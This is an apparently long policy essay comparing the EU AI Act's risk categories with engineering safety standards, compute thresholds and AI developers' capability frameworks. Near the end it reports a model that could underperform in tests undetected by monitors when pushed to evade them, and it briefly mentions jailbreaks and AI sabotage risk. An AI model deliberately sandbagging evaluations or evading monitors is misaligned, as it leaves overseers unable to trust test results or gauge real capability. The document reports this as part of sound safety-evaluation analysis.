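The Act defines risk as engineers do, and it borrows their test of what happens when a part fails. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* describes an AI that adjusts combustion in a household gas appliance. The draft guidelines count it as a safety component, even if its provider says it is only meant to save fuel, because a failure could cause an explosion or release carbon monoxide. The Digital Omnibus keeps this test and clarifies that AI used only for convenience or efficiency is not a safety component if its failure poses no danger.

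Otherwise, the Act reverses the order that car engineers follow. They analyse hazards to determine the risk level, whereas the provider of a hiring tool looks up the tool's category first and must then analyse hazards because that category is high-risk. This analysis, required by Article 9, affects which safeguards the provider needs but cannot change the tool's risk level.

Legislators have in effect rated whole groups of systems in advance. Article 7 lists what the Commission must consider before it adds a use to Annex III, including how widely people use such AI, how much harm it could do, whether a person can override it and whether the harm can be reversed. These factors resemble the severity, exposure and control ratings in engineering standards. The four products built on one model illustrate how rating whole groups in advance differs from the approach in those standards.

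| Setting | Software index under MIL-STD-882E (1 is strictest) | Category under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Writing aid | 5 | Transparency duties |
| Hospital triage | 3 if nurses assess every patient anyway, 1 if they must act on the ranking at once | High-risk, since Annex III lists emergency triage |
| Plant control | 1 or 2 | High-risk if the AI is a safety component of pressure equipment that an outside body must assess |
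| Agent with access to a company's computers | 3 to 1 | Depends on its purpose, and ordinary office work is not listed |

The two methods agree on the writing aid and largely on the plant. They differ on triage because the military standard gives credit for nurses who assess every patient themselves, while the draft guidelines do not. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a second article with that title, explains that under the guidelines human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, and therefore cannot change its category. This caution has an advantage because nurses who check every ranking in the first month may stop checking by the sixth. But the tool's category stays the same even if a hospital redesigns its procedure to make the tool less critical.

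A larger gap is that Annex III does not list what an agent can access. The draft guidelines treat linked agents as one system if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose, which stops companies from splitting a hiring tool into harmless-looking pieces. But an office agent that comes across the password for the fire alarms has no high-risk purpose, even though that access makes it dangerous.

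The high-risk category also has no grades within it. DO-178C requires far more at level A than at level D, but the triage tool and the hiring tool must meet the same requirements under the Act. Some duties vary, but often with the size of the company rather than with risk, and a small company's triage tool can harm a patient as badly as a large company's. Article 17 makes the quality management system proportionate to the size of the provider's organisation, and smaller companies can use a simplified form for their technical documentation. They must still achieve the rigor needed to comply.

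### Are fixed lists a reasonable substitute?

Lists let companies find out early and cheaply whether a system counts as high-risk. A software company can read Annex III before it writes any code, and will usually reach the same answer as its competitors. If a company had to rate the risk of its own hiring tool, it would be very unsure how often the tool rejects people unfairly, and would have a financial reason to assume that it rarely does. There is also no agreed tolerable frequency for discrimination, as there can be for ruptured pressure vessels. Elected legislators are arguably better placed than engineers to decide which uses deserve the most care.

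However, it is still not fully certain which systems count as high-risk. According to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines*, the Commission had until 2 February 2026 to issue guidelines on the question, but it published only a draft, in three documents, on 19 May. A company that wrongly treats its system as high-risk pays for work it does not need, while one that fails to recognise a high-risk system risks a fine.

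Critics can also object that the categories are too coarse. A tool that sorts 20 applications for a weekend job in a café falls into the same legal category as one that filters applicants for every hospital in a country. If the hospital tool handles 200,000 applications a year, a bias in it affects 10,000 times as many people.

In EU law, this objection falls under proportionality, the principle that a measure must not go beyond what its aim requires. Full documentation and a quality management system might be excessive for the café's tool if a person reads every application. The Commission responds in its draft guidelines by reading the lists fairly narrowly, so most smart-home appliances fall outside the high-risk category. The exception in Article 6(3) addresses the objection more directly because it applies to individual systems. But it probably wouldn't help the café, since ranking applicants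 involves profiling.

That exception can only lower a system's category. No rule lets an authority raise an unlisted system to high-risk because its own hazards are severe. The Commission would have to add the use to Annex III, and Article 7 allows this only within the eight existing areas. Covering an unlisted danger could therefore take years or require a new law.

A list seems a good way to decide who has to do a hazard analysis, because it takes little work to apply and is hard to manipulate, but it is a poor way to decide how demanding the analysis should be. The Act could keep its lists to decide who does the analysis and add grades within the high-risk category to set how demanding it is. Providers would then have to supply estimates of exposure and control, which the lists now make unnecessary.

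One of the 2026 amendments already requires systems to be judged individually. From 2 December 2026, the Digital Omnibus bans AI that generates intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban on selling such AI covers systems made for this purpose, and also any system for which such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result if the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Whether a general image generator can legally be sold may therefore depend on its filters. This rule follows the hazard much more closely than Annex III does, but providers have to judge for themselves whether their filters are good enough.

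### The position in December 2026

The Act's duties take effect at different times, and the rules for models are well ahead of those for high-risk systems.

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Duties of model providers (Articles 53 and 55) | Apply since 2 August 2025; the Commission can investigate and fine since 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency duties (Article 50) | Since 2 August 2026, with some extra time for marking content from older systems |
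| High-risk uses in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in Annex I products | From 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to start in August 2026. Article 25 is among them, so the hotel does not yet have a provider's duties, and suppliers and providers do not yet need written agreements. A hiring tool that goes on sale before December 2027 will stay outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

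The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. According to Mondaq, it asked developers about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and sent a separate set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, adds that providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about Article 55. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself, order changes, restrict the model in the EU, or fine its provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

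*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also covers an open letter by civil society groups and researchers, who complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about training compute and test results. The EU may struggle to do so soon, since the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

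Standards are further behind. The Act's requirements are general (a high-risk system needs an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example), and harmonised standards are meant to make them specific enough for companies to follow and assessors to check. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the articles it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the delay was one reason the high-risk rules were postponed.

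The first harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management, arrived in October 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that following it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17. The other standards, including the one on risk management, were still in development that month. European Parliament Research notes that the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models and pointed developers to the Code of Practice, which gives no presumption of conformity. In late November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for the standards bodies to work more openly. The provider of a hiring tool can therefore use a harmonised standard to show that its quality management meets the Act's requirements, but there is not yet one it can use to show that it looked for hazards thoroughly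 enough.

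## How well does training compute stand in for risk?

The AI Act classifies systems by their use but models mainly by training compute, with a threshold of 10^25 operations. California and New York also use training compute, with a higher threshold. Training compute is not one of the five inputs engineers use to derive an integrity level, so it is a useful guide only if it correlates with something that affects risk.

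### Why regulators chose compute

Regulators wanted a measure they could apply before a model reached the public, and compute is one of the few available before training begins. Large training runs occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months, so a developer knows roughly how much computation a run will need before it starts. Developers can test what the model can do only once it exists. Safety engineering also requires early grading, since a team that follows DO-178C needs to know its software's level before it writes the code.

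Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defence of training compute as a measure of risk in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They rely on *scaling laws*, the observed relationships between the amount of computation used in training and how well a model predicts text. Models that predict better tend to be more capable, and many capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in software, also help attackers. They add that people will use more capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily, which makes the models' failures more serious. Compute is therefore a very rough stand-in for people's exposure to a model's failures, as well as for its ability.

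Outsiders can also check a developer's compute figure. A cloud company knows how many chips it rented out and for how long, and it can report this without seeing the developer's data or code. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses further checks, including comparing two methods of measurement, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters for undeclared training runs.

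Compute also tracks cost. *Data on AI Models*, a public database from the research institute Epoch AI, puts the cost of training a model with about 10^25 operations in the tens of millions of dollars. A threshold at that level exempts most small companies and universities. This is a good reason to place duties there, but a developer's ability to afford them doesn't indicate how dangerous its model is.

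### The thresholds in force

| Training compute above | Law or guidance | Effect | Revenue condition | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | Commission guidelines on the AI Act | Indicates a general-purpose model, if it can generate language, or images or video from text | None | Since August 2025, as guidance |
| 10^25 | AI Act, Article 51 | Presumption of systemic risk | None | Since August 2025 |
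| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | Reports on new models and on critical safety incidents | Above $500 million a year, the developer must also publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risk | Since January 2026 |
| 10^26 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Duties close to California's | The main duties apply above $500 million a year | From January 2027 |

The EU figures are only presumptions. A model above 10^23 can fall outside the general-purpose rules if it performs only one narrow task, and the Commission can still designate a model below 10^25 as a systemic-risk model. The American figures are part of the definition of a frontier model, so a model below 10^26 is outside both state laws however capable it is.

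The revenue conditions depend on the developer rather than the model, so a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no sales could train the world's most capable model and still avoid California's heaviest duties. New York's legislature first passed a version based on training cost, which would have covered such a company, but the final law followed California's.

The American threshold dates from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the order set the threshold at 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

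### Estimating training compute

Anyone who knows a language model's size and the amount of text it learned from can estimate its training compute with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the word fragments it reads. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. It then performs about four more per parameter to calculate how to adjust the model, for a total of about six.

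Take a model with 70 billion parameters:

- On 15 trillion tokens, training uses 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold.
- On 24 trillion tokens, it uses 6 × 70 billion × 24 trillion = 1.01 × 10^25, which is just above.

The EU's lower figure, 10^23, is typical for models with one billion parameters trained on large datasets, according to the European Commission. By the formula, such a model reaches that figure at about 17 trillion tokens.

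The total can also be estimated from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Heim and Koessler give the example of the Nvidia A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. Real training runs achieve only part of that speed. At 40% of it, 10,000 of these chips would finish the smaller run in about 58 days and the larger one in about 93. An inspector who has both the developer's token count and the cloud company's records can compare the two estimates, and a large gap would suggest a mistake or a false declaration.

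For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the formula should count only the parameters used for each token. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting the 37 billion gives 3.3 × 10^24, about a third of the EU threshold, while counting all 671 billion by mistake would give 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold.

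Outsiders often lack even these figures, because many developers no longer publish them. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose training compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Llama 3 70B, which has the size and training data of the smaller run above, was estimated at 2.0 × 10^25, on the wrong side of the threshold. The estimate for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B was also on the wrong side. Regulators with access to records can therefore check a developer's figure fairly well, but the public mostly cannot.

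### What changes in hazard at the threshold

The two training runs above differ by 9 trillion tokens, which is enough to bring the larger model under the extra duties in Article 55.

A published scaling law gives a rough idea of how much better the larger run would be. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this equation to several hundred training runs at Google DeepMind:

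loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ parameters^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ tokens^0.28

*Loss* measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion lowers the loss from about 1.857 to 1.847, or 0.6%. The equation describes much smaller runs, so the exact values are unreliable, but the difference is probably small. Nobody knows how to convert a difference in loss into a change in the model's ability to help with a weapon.

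The hazards that depend on how the model is used hardly change either. A hospital that relies on the model for triage has the same patients, nurses and time pressure whichever version it buys. If the extra data makes the larger model slightly more accurate, triage becomes a little safer even though the larger model falls in the stricter class.

For model-borne hazards, the content of the 9 trillion tokens matters more than their number. Papers on how viruses spread might add a lot to an attacker's options, while recipes and sports reports would add little, but the formula gives the same total for the same number of tokens of either. A developer could also make the model less dangerous by removing virology from the data, which wouldn't change its training compute much.

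Every cut-off treats some nearly identical cases differently, so it would be unfair to criticize compute thresholds for that alone. For example, a shutdown that may fail on one demand in 990 needs SIL 2, while one that may fail on one in 1,010 needs SIL 3. But SILs are defined by a permitted probability of failure, so even a small change in that probability changes the risk, whereas a small change in training compute may not. The case for compute depends on large differences, such as a hundredfold difference in training compute between two models.

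### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for ability and an even cruder one for risk. They therefore want regulators to use it only to decide which models need further scrutiny. Developers whose models exceed a compute threshold would notify the regulator, test their models and assess the risks, and the results would help determine which safeguards each model needs. They would allow precautionary safeguards above the threshold as long as the developer can later remove any that prove unnecessary. They think most AI rules should not depend on compute.

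The AI Act mostly follows this pattern, since a developer can contest the classification. The duties apply while the Commission considers the developer's argument and end if it agrees. Regulators have also gained information through the threshold that they would otherwise lack. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office spent the year from August 2025 receiving information from developers of the most advanced models and discussing with them how they assess and reduce risks.

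If a compute threshold catches a harmless model, the developer pays for unnecessary tests. Missing a dangerous model is the more serious error, because perhaps nobody outside the company will examine it before release. For example, Epoch's search for models above 10^25 FLOP found none in biology, so a threshold at that level would miss a specialized protein-design model even if it could help design a toxin. Heim and Koessler respond to the danger of missed models partly by pointing to other laws that cover specialized AI.

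Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued against the thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She thinks the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that governments overestimate how well anyone can predict abilities from scale. One of her main pieces of evidence is that small recent models often outperform much larger old ones. She cites Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B from the previous year. By the formula above, the newer model used about a fifth of the training compute.

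Better methods and data account for most such reversals. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, and the Commission gained its powers to enforce the rules for models 32 months later. At the eight-month rate, the compute needed would have halved four times in that period, so a developer could match a 2023 model trained with 10^25 operations using only about 6 × 10^23. A model that good would have been near the frontier when negotiators chose the threshold, but the compute needed to train it would now be far below that threshold.

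Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper lacks nuance about what compute thresholds are for. They expect the link between compute and risk to shift gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust, so the disagreement is partly about how quickly governments can act. Hooker does accept some uses of compute. She suggests thresholds that are updated as the field changes and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk. Heim and Koessler consider similar combinations, such as compute with ability tests or numbers of users.

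Their reply is a good answer to the claim that compute is useless, because nobody has found another measure that is as easy to apply before training, but it is a weaker answer to Hooker's evidence about small models. As methods improve, models below a fixed compute threshold become more capable, and the filter misses them. This matters most if an ability becomes dangerous at a fixed level. A model that can teach a novice to make a weapon doesn't become safer because newer models can do much more.

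### How the link has weakened since 2024

Epoch's *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute than GPT-4.5*, published in September 2025, gives a counterexample. It estimated that GPT-5, though newer and generally more capable, had probably needed less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had apparently got more from extra training on a smaller model than from building another very large one. The estimate relies on indirect evidence because OpenAI has not published the figures, and Epoch expected the next generation to use more compute again. If the estimate is right, a law with a compute threshold between the two models would have applied stricter duties to the weaker one.

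Most training compute used to go into *pre-training*, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in this stage. They reported that later fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much, and 14% in the largest typical case they knew of. Even then, a stage that added little to the total could have a large effect on what a model could do. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements after pre-training could raise a model's abilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

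That stage has since grown. To train *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, developers have a model attempt many problems and reinforce the attempts that succeed. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented this stage as using about as much computation as pre-training. If so, counting only pre-training would miss about half the total.

Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) discusses a related problem, which is that training compute does not include *inference*, the computation a model performs when it produces an answer. Users can often get better results from the same model by letting it reason for longer or by choosing the best of many attempts. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model uses about 1.4 × 10^14 operations for a 1,000-token answer, and about a hundred times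 as many if it first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning. Its training compute is 6.3 × 10^24 operations in both cases.

Ord warns that rapid growth in inference after release would undermine governance based on training compute. A regulator would grade the model once, and users could then get more out of it than that grade reflected. Users' choices about how much computation to spend on an answer are part of the operational context, so grading by training compute would no longer avoid questions about use. Cost limits the danger somewhat, because someone has to pay for every long answer, and a hospital or a lone criminal may not be able to afford as much computation as a government.

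Ord thinks the consequences for governance are harder to predict if developers instead use the extra inference during training. A model could reason at length, and the developer could train its successor to reach the same answers more quickly. Much of the computation would then go into producing training material, and whether it counts toward a threshold depends on the counting rules. The AI Act's recitals include synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the total, while California's law names fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

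Epoch lists o1, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, as above the 10^25 threshold, but considers o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini probably too small to reach it. These small models did much better at competition mathematics than GPT-4o, which is above the threshold. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which the company built on V3, also performed about as well as o1 on many benchmarks when it appeared. The regulators' argument for compute depends on large models being more capable in general, so these results matter even though skill in mathematics is not a hazard.

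Erben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a study for the Commission's research centre, though the opinions are theirs and not the Commission's. They find that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened because of reasoning at the time of use, synthetic data, and training methods in which models learn from their own attempts. Frequent updates also make it harder to tell a new model from a new version of an old one. Heim, a defender of compute thresholds, is one of the four named authors, so the concern no longer comes only from critics.

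Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to changing the released model's parameters, with specific exclusions. This would cover far more than pre-training, but not the computation a customer buys after release. They still consider compute the best available proxy before release, because the alternatives are harder to measure. They advise using it to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not to mark a particular level of ability over time.

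That advice fits the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. It also makes a model's grade depend on other models, unlike an integrity level. A brake controller that needs ASIL D today will still need it if someone invents a more dangerous component. Under a top-20 rule, a model could leave the strict class because 20 larger ones had appeared, even if it could help attackers as much as before. The rule is a sensible way to direct a regulator's limited staff towards the models whose abilities are least familiar, but it gives no assurance about the models that drop out.

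### How many models exceed 10^25

Secondary reports give confusing counts. For example, Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026* reports that the number of models rose from 12 to more than 30 in under two weeks. This can't be right, because Epoch had already found over 30 by June 2025. The 12 may be the number of developers, since Epoch's list contains models from 12 companies.

The list has 33 publicly announced models at or above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch has another 22 that it thinks are probably below the threshold but cannot rule out. It rates only nine of the 33 compute estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative. The list stops in mid-2025, so 33 is a minimum for today. Developers announced about two models of this size a month in 2024. At that pace, the total would be around 70 by the end of 2026.

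The models on the list have little in common except size. They include video generators such as OpenAI's Sora, whose hazards mostly differ from those of a model that writes software. The list also includes Inflection-2, a 2023 chatbot model that newer and much smaller models surpass.

Fewer models are subject to duties under the AI Act for now. Some of the 33 may never go on sale in the EU, and Meta was still training one of them when Epoch counted it. Nearly all of the 33 were released before August 2025, so their developers have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts that the number of models above 10^25 FLOP will grow to between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

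Models are starting to pass the American threshold too. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its dataset above 10^26. The report projects about 30 notable models above that figure by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. New York's law may therefore take effect with about as many models above its threshold as the EU had above its own in mid-2025. Epoch had already counted at least 324 models above the lower EU figure of 10^23.

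### Whether the EU will change its threshold

The Commission must adjust the 10^25 threshold when technological developments require it, and can do so through a *delegated act* rather than a full new law. It has considered a change but does not appear to have made one. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. As of February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). In April it still had not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The July amendments did not suspend or postpone the duties for general-purpose models, according to *EU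 AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (Mondaq).

France and Germany want a higher compute threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. The growth in training compute is also a technical reason to raise it. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. The threshold was close to the frontier in 2023 but is now a fiftieth of the compute used for Grok 4.

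Raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove most of the models on Epoch's list, including both from the French company Mistral. Of the 25 models with a numerical estimate, only Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3 would remain. The AI Office's small evaluation team could then concentrate on fewer developers. But better training methods let developers reach the same abilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler acknowledge both pressures and say it is not obvious which way a threshold should move.

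If the Commission raises the compute threshold, it will depend more on its power to designate capable models that fall below it. But LexisNexis reports that the Commission gave work on the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority for 2026. Without that work, a higher threshold would leave more of the most serious errors uncorrected, those in which a capable model gets no outside scrutiny.

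## How do AI developers set safeguards by measured capability?

Developers can test what an existing model can do instead of inferring it from training compute. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that ties safeguards to *capability thresholds*, which describe abilities that would make a model much more dangerous. The policies mainly cover hazards that come from the model itself, such as helping someone make a weapon.

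### From a severe harm to a safeguard

The three policies differ in wording, but the procedure is much the same:

1. The developer chooses a severe harm, such as a biological attack that kills thousands of people.
2. It describes how a model could contribute. Perhaps some people with a little scientific training would carry out such an attack if they had the practical knowledge, which a model might supply. This description is called a *threat model*.
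3. It states the ability that would matter, which here is giving such people enough help to succeed.
4. It tests the model for that ability.
5. If the model has the ability, or might have it, the developer applies the safeguards that the policy attaches to it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) excludes many harms from its closest tracking. It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an area most closely only if a model could plausibly lead to such harm, tests can measure the relevant ability, and people could not have caused the harm with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Mistakes by a model that triages patients would probably not qualify, even if they killed thousands of people over several years, because hospitals could notice the problem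 and stop using the model.

Some capabilities are easier to test than others. In cybersecurity, testers can give the model a copy of a real browser and see whether it breaks in. They cannot ask it to help make a real biological weapon, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as its answers to questions that only specialists can normally answer. A good score does not show whether a novice using the model could do the laboratory work.

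### Three developers' thresholds

OpenAI's framework has two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, and a Critical model creates a new kind of danger.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training create known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production process without people |
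| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for useful security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a good mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research |

In cybersecurity, for example, a model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI must then protect it against theft, add safeguards against misuse before releasing it to customers, and guard against the model's own unauthorized actions before using it widely inside the company. A model that is High in self-improvement requires only the protection against theft. If a model reaches Critical in any of the three areas, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has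 specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified any such safeguards and that the framework does not discuss the tests in detail.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has four thresholds. Two of them, CB-1 and CB-2, concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop a new weapon with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse. A well-funded team could then use the model instead of recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists. The other two cover AI systems that could sabotage the organisations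 relying on them, and systems that automate research.

At CB-1, Anthropic applies its ASL-3 protections. Separate AI filters screen for dangerous requests and answers, though vetted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also rewards outsiders for finding *jailbreaks*, or ways around the safeguards, and protects the model's weights against theft. At CB-2, it plans to apply protections that are at least as strong to a wider range of uses, and to warn policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon.

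Anthropic recommends that the industry as a whole go further than this at CB-2, so that even attackers with plenty of money and staff are unlikely to get round the safeguards or steal the model. But it says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own. The car standard, by contrast, requires all the ASIL D work for a brake controller rated ASIL D, whatever competing manufacturers do.

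Developers can also set quite different thresholds for a similar danger. Anthropic's research threshold is met if AI doubles the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have. If better methods and more compute together normally give a ninefold increase in a year, doubling the rate would give a 9 × 9, or 81-fold, increase. One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical level is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If AI tripled a company's rate of progress, the company would pass Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of this OpenAI test.

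Google DeepMind calls its thresholds *critical capability levels*. Under the September 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the level for biological and similar weapons if it could help people with low to moderate resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm combines likelihood with severity, so this threshold is closer to an engineer's idea of risk than a bare description of ability would be, but it does not put a number on the harm. Reaching the level triggers security against theft and a review of the safeguards before release. DeepMind also sets an alert level somewhat below the critical one to give its staff time to prepare.

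### What Anthropic's 2026 rewrite changed

Anthropic's earlier policies were more like integrity levels, with numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs) that each had a list of required controls. In the first version, from September 2023, a level described both a class of models and the safeguards for it. From October 2024, a level described only the safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determined when a model needed them. Industrial engineers similarly separate the SIL that a function requires from the systematic capability of a component.

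Under the May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model with ASL-2 safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds. If the model had passed a threshold, Anthropic had to put ASL-3 safeguards in place and check that the model did not need stronger ones.

The rewrite of 24 February 2026 kept the numbers only as names for existing models' safeguards. Anthropic no longer lists controls for future levels, because it found such lists too rigid. It now wants developers to make a strong argument that the risk is low, using evidence they choose. Adler and Klaes recommended the same move from fixed tables to assurance cases. The drawback in both cases is that outsiders no longer know in advance which controls to look for. Anthropic concedes that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good argument,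 and thinks third parties should ultimately judge the arguments.

The rewrite also weakened the link between the threshold and the safeguards. Anthropic had previously committed to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now commits to delaying a model only if it has a clear lead in developing a model that could automate AI research, or if every competitor with such a model can show that its own risks are contained. Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development.

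This is a reasonable worry, but acting on it makes the required safeguards depend on other companies as well as on the hazard. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, counts the loss of the earlier commitment among his main complaints. Anthropic can still choose to wait. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks in November 2026 to improve its security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the delay.

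### Risk tiers in the EU Code of Practice

All three companies have signed the EU's Code of Practice, under which capability thresholds help show compliance with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter calls for developers to define *systemic risk tiers* for each main systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, though developers may also base them on the model's tendencies or on risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Developers must also explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, allow for a safety margin, and estimate when they will reach the next tier.

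The Code requires a developer to define a tier that its model has not reached, so the scale always extends beyond the model's current abilities. OpenAI's 2025 framework has no tier above Critical, so the company would apparently have to add one if a model were already Critical in cybersecurity. But the Code lets each developer decide what ability each tier describes. The same ability may therefore fall in one company's second tier and another's third, so a regulator cannot compare models by tier number as an aircraft certifier can compare levels A and B.

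### Showing an ability and ruling it out

A single success can show that a model has an ability. To rule the ability out, testers must show that nobody else could get the model to succeed, even with better tools, more patience or cleverer prompts.

Suppose a model can break into a well-defended server on 1% of its attempts, and that each attempt is independent. If testers give it 20 attempts, they have an 82% chance of seeing no successes. A criminal who gives it 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. The testers would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a success, and even that would be too few if the criminal used the model more skilfully than they did.

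Anthropic's first policy tried to deal with this by setting a fixed margin. It required tests that would give warning while a model still needed about six times as much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) to reach a threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the figure because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the margin should be. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance and required a positive case that the model was far enough from each threshold.

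Showing that a model is below a capability threshold has become harder as models improve. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its research threshold, but said that reaching this conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, even if the model had not crossed the threshold.

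A model might also hide what it can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could underperform in tests without its monitors noticing when researchers pushed it to evade them. OpenAI found this under artificial conditions, and its other tests suggest that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules. Still, if a model can do this when asked, a low score is weaker evidence of limited ability than it used to be. If testers cannot overcome the underperformance, OpenAI's framework has them assume a cautious upper limit on the model's real ability.

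These difficulties explain why developers sometimes assign a higher tier before they have proof. Car engineers have a similar convention of choosing the more cautious rating when in doubt. Safeguards also take time to build, so a developer that waited for certainty might have a dangerous model on its computers before the safeguards were ready.

OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring requires additional compute equal to about 20% of the inference compute being monitored. This gives developers a strong reason not to apply it to small models that cannot do much damage. Cautious filters also sometimes block customers who are trying to fix security flaws.

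### Tier decisions in 2026

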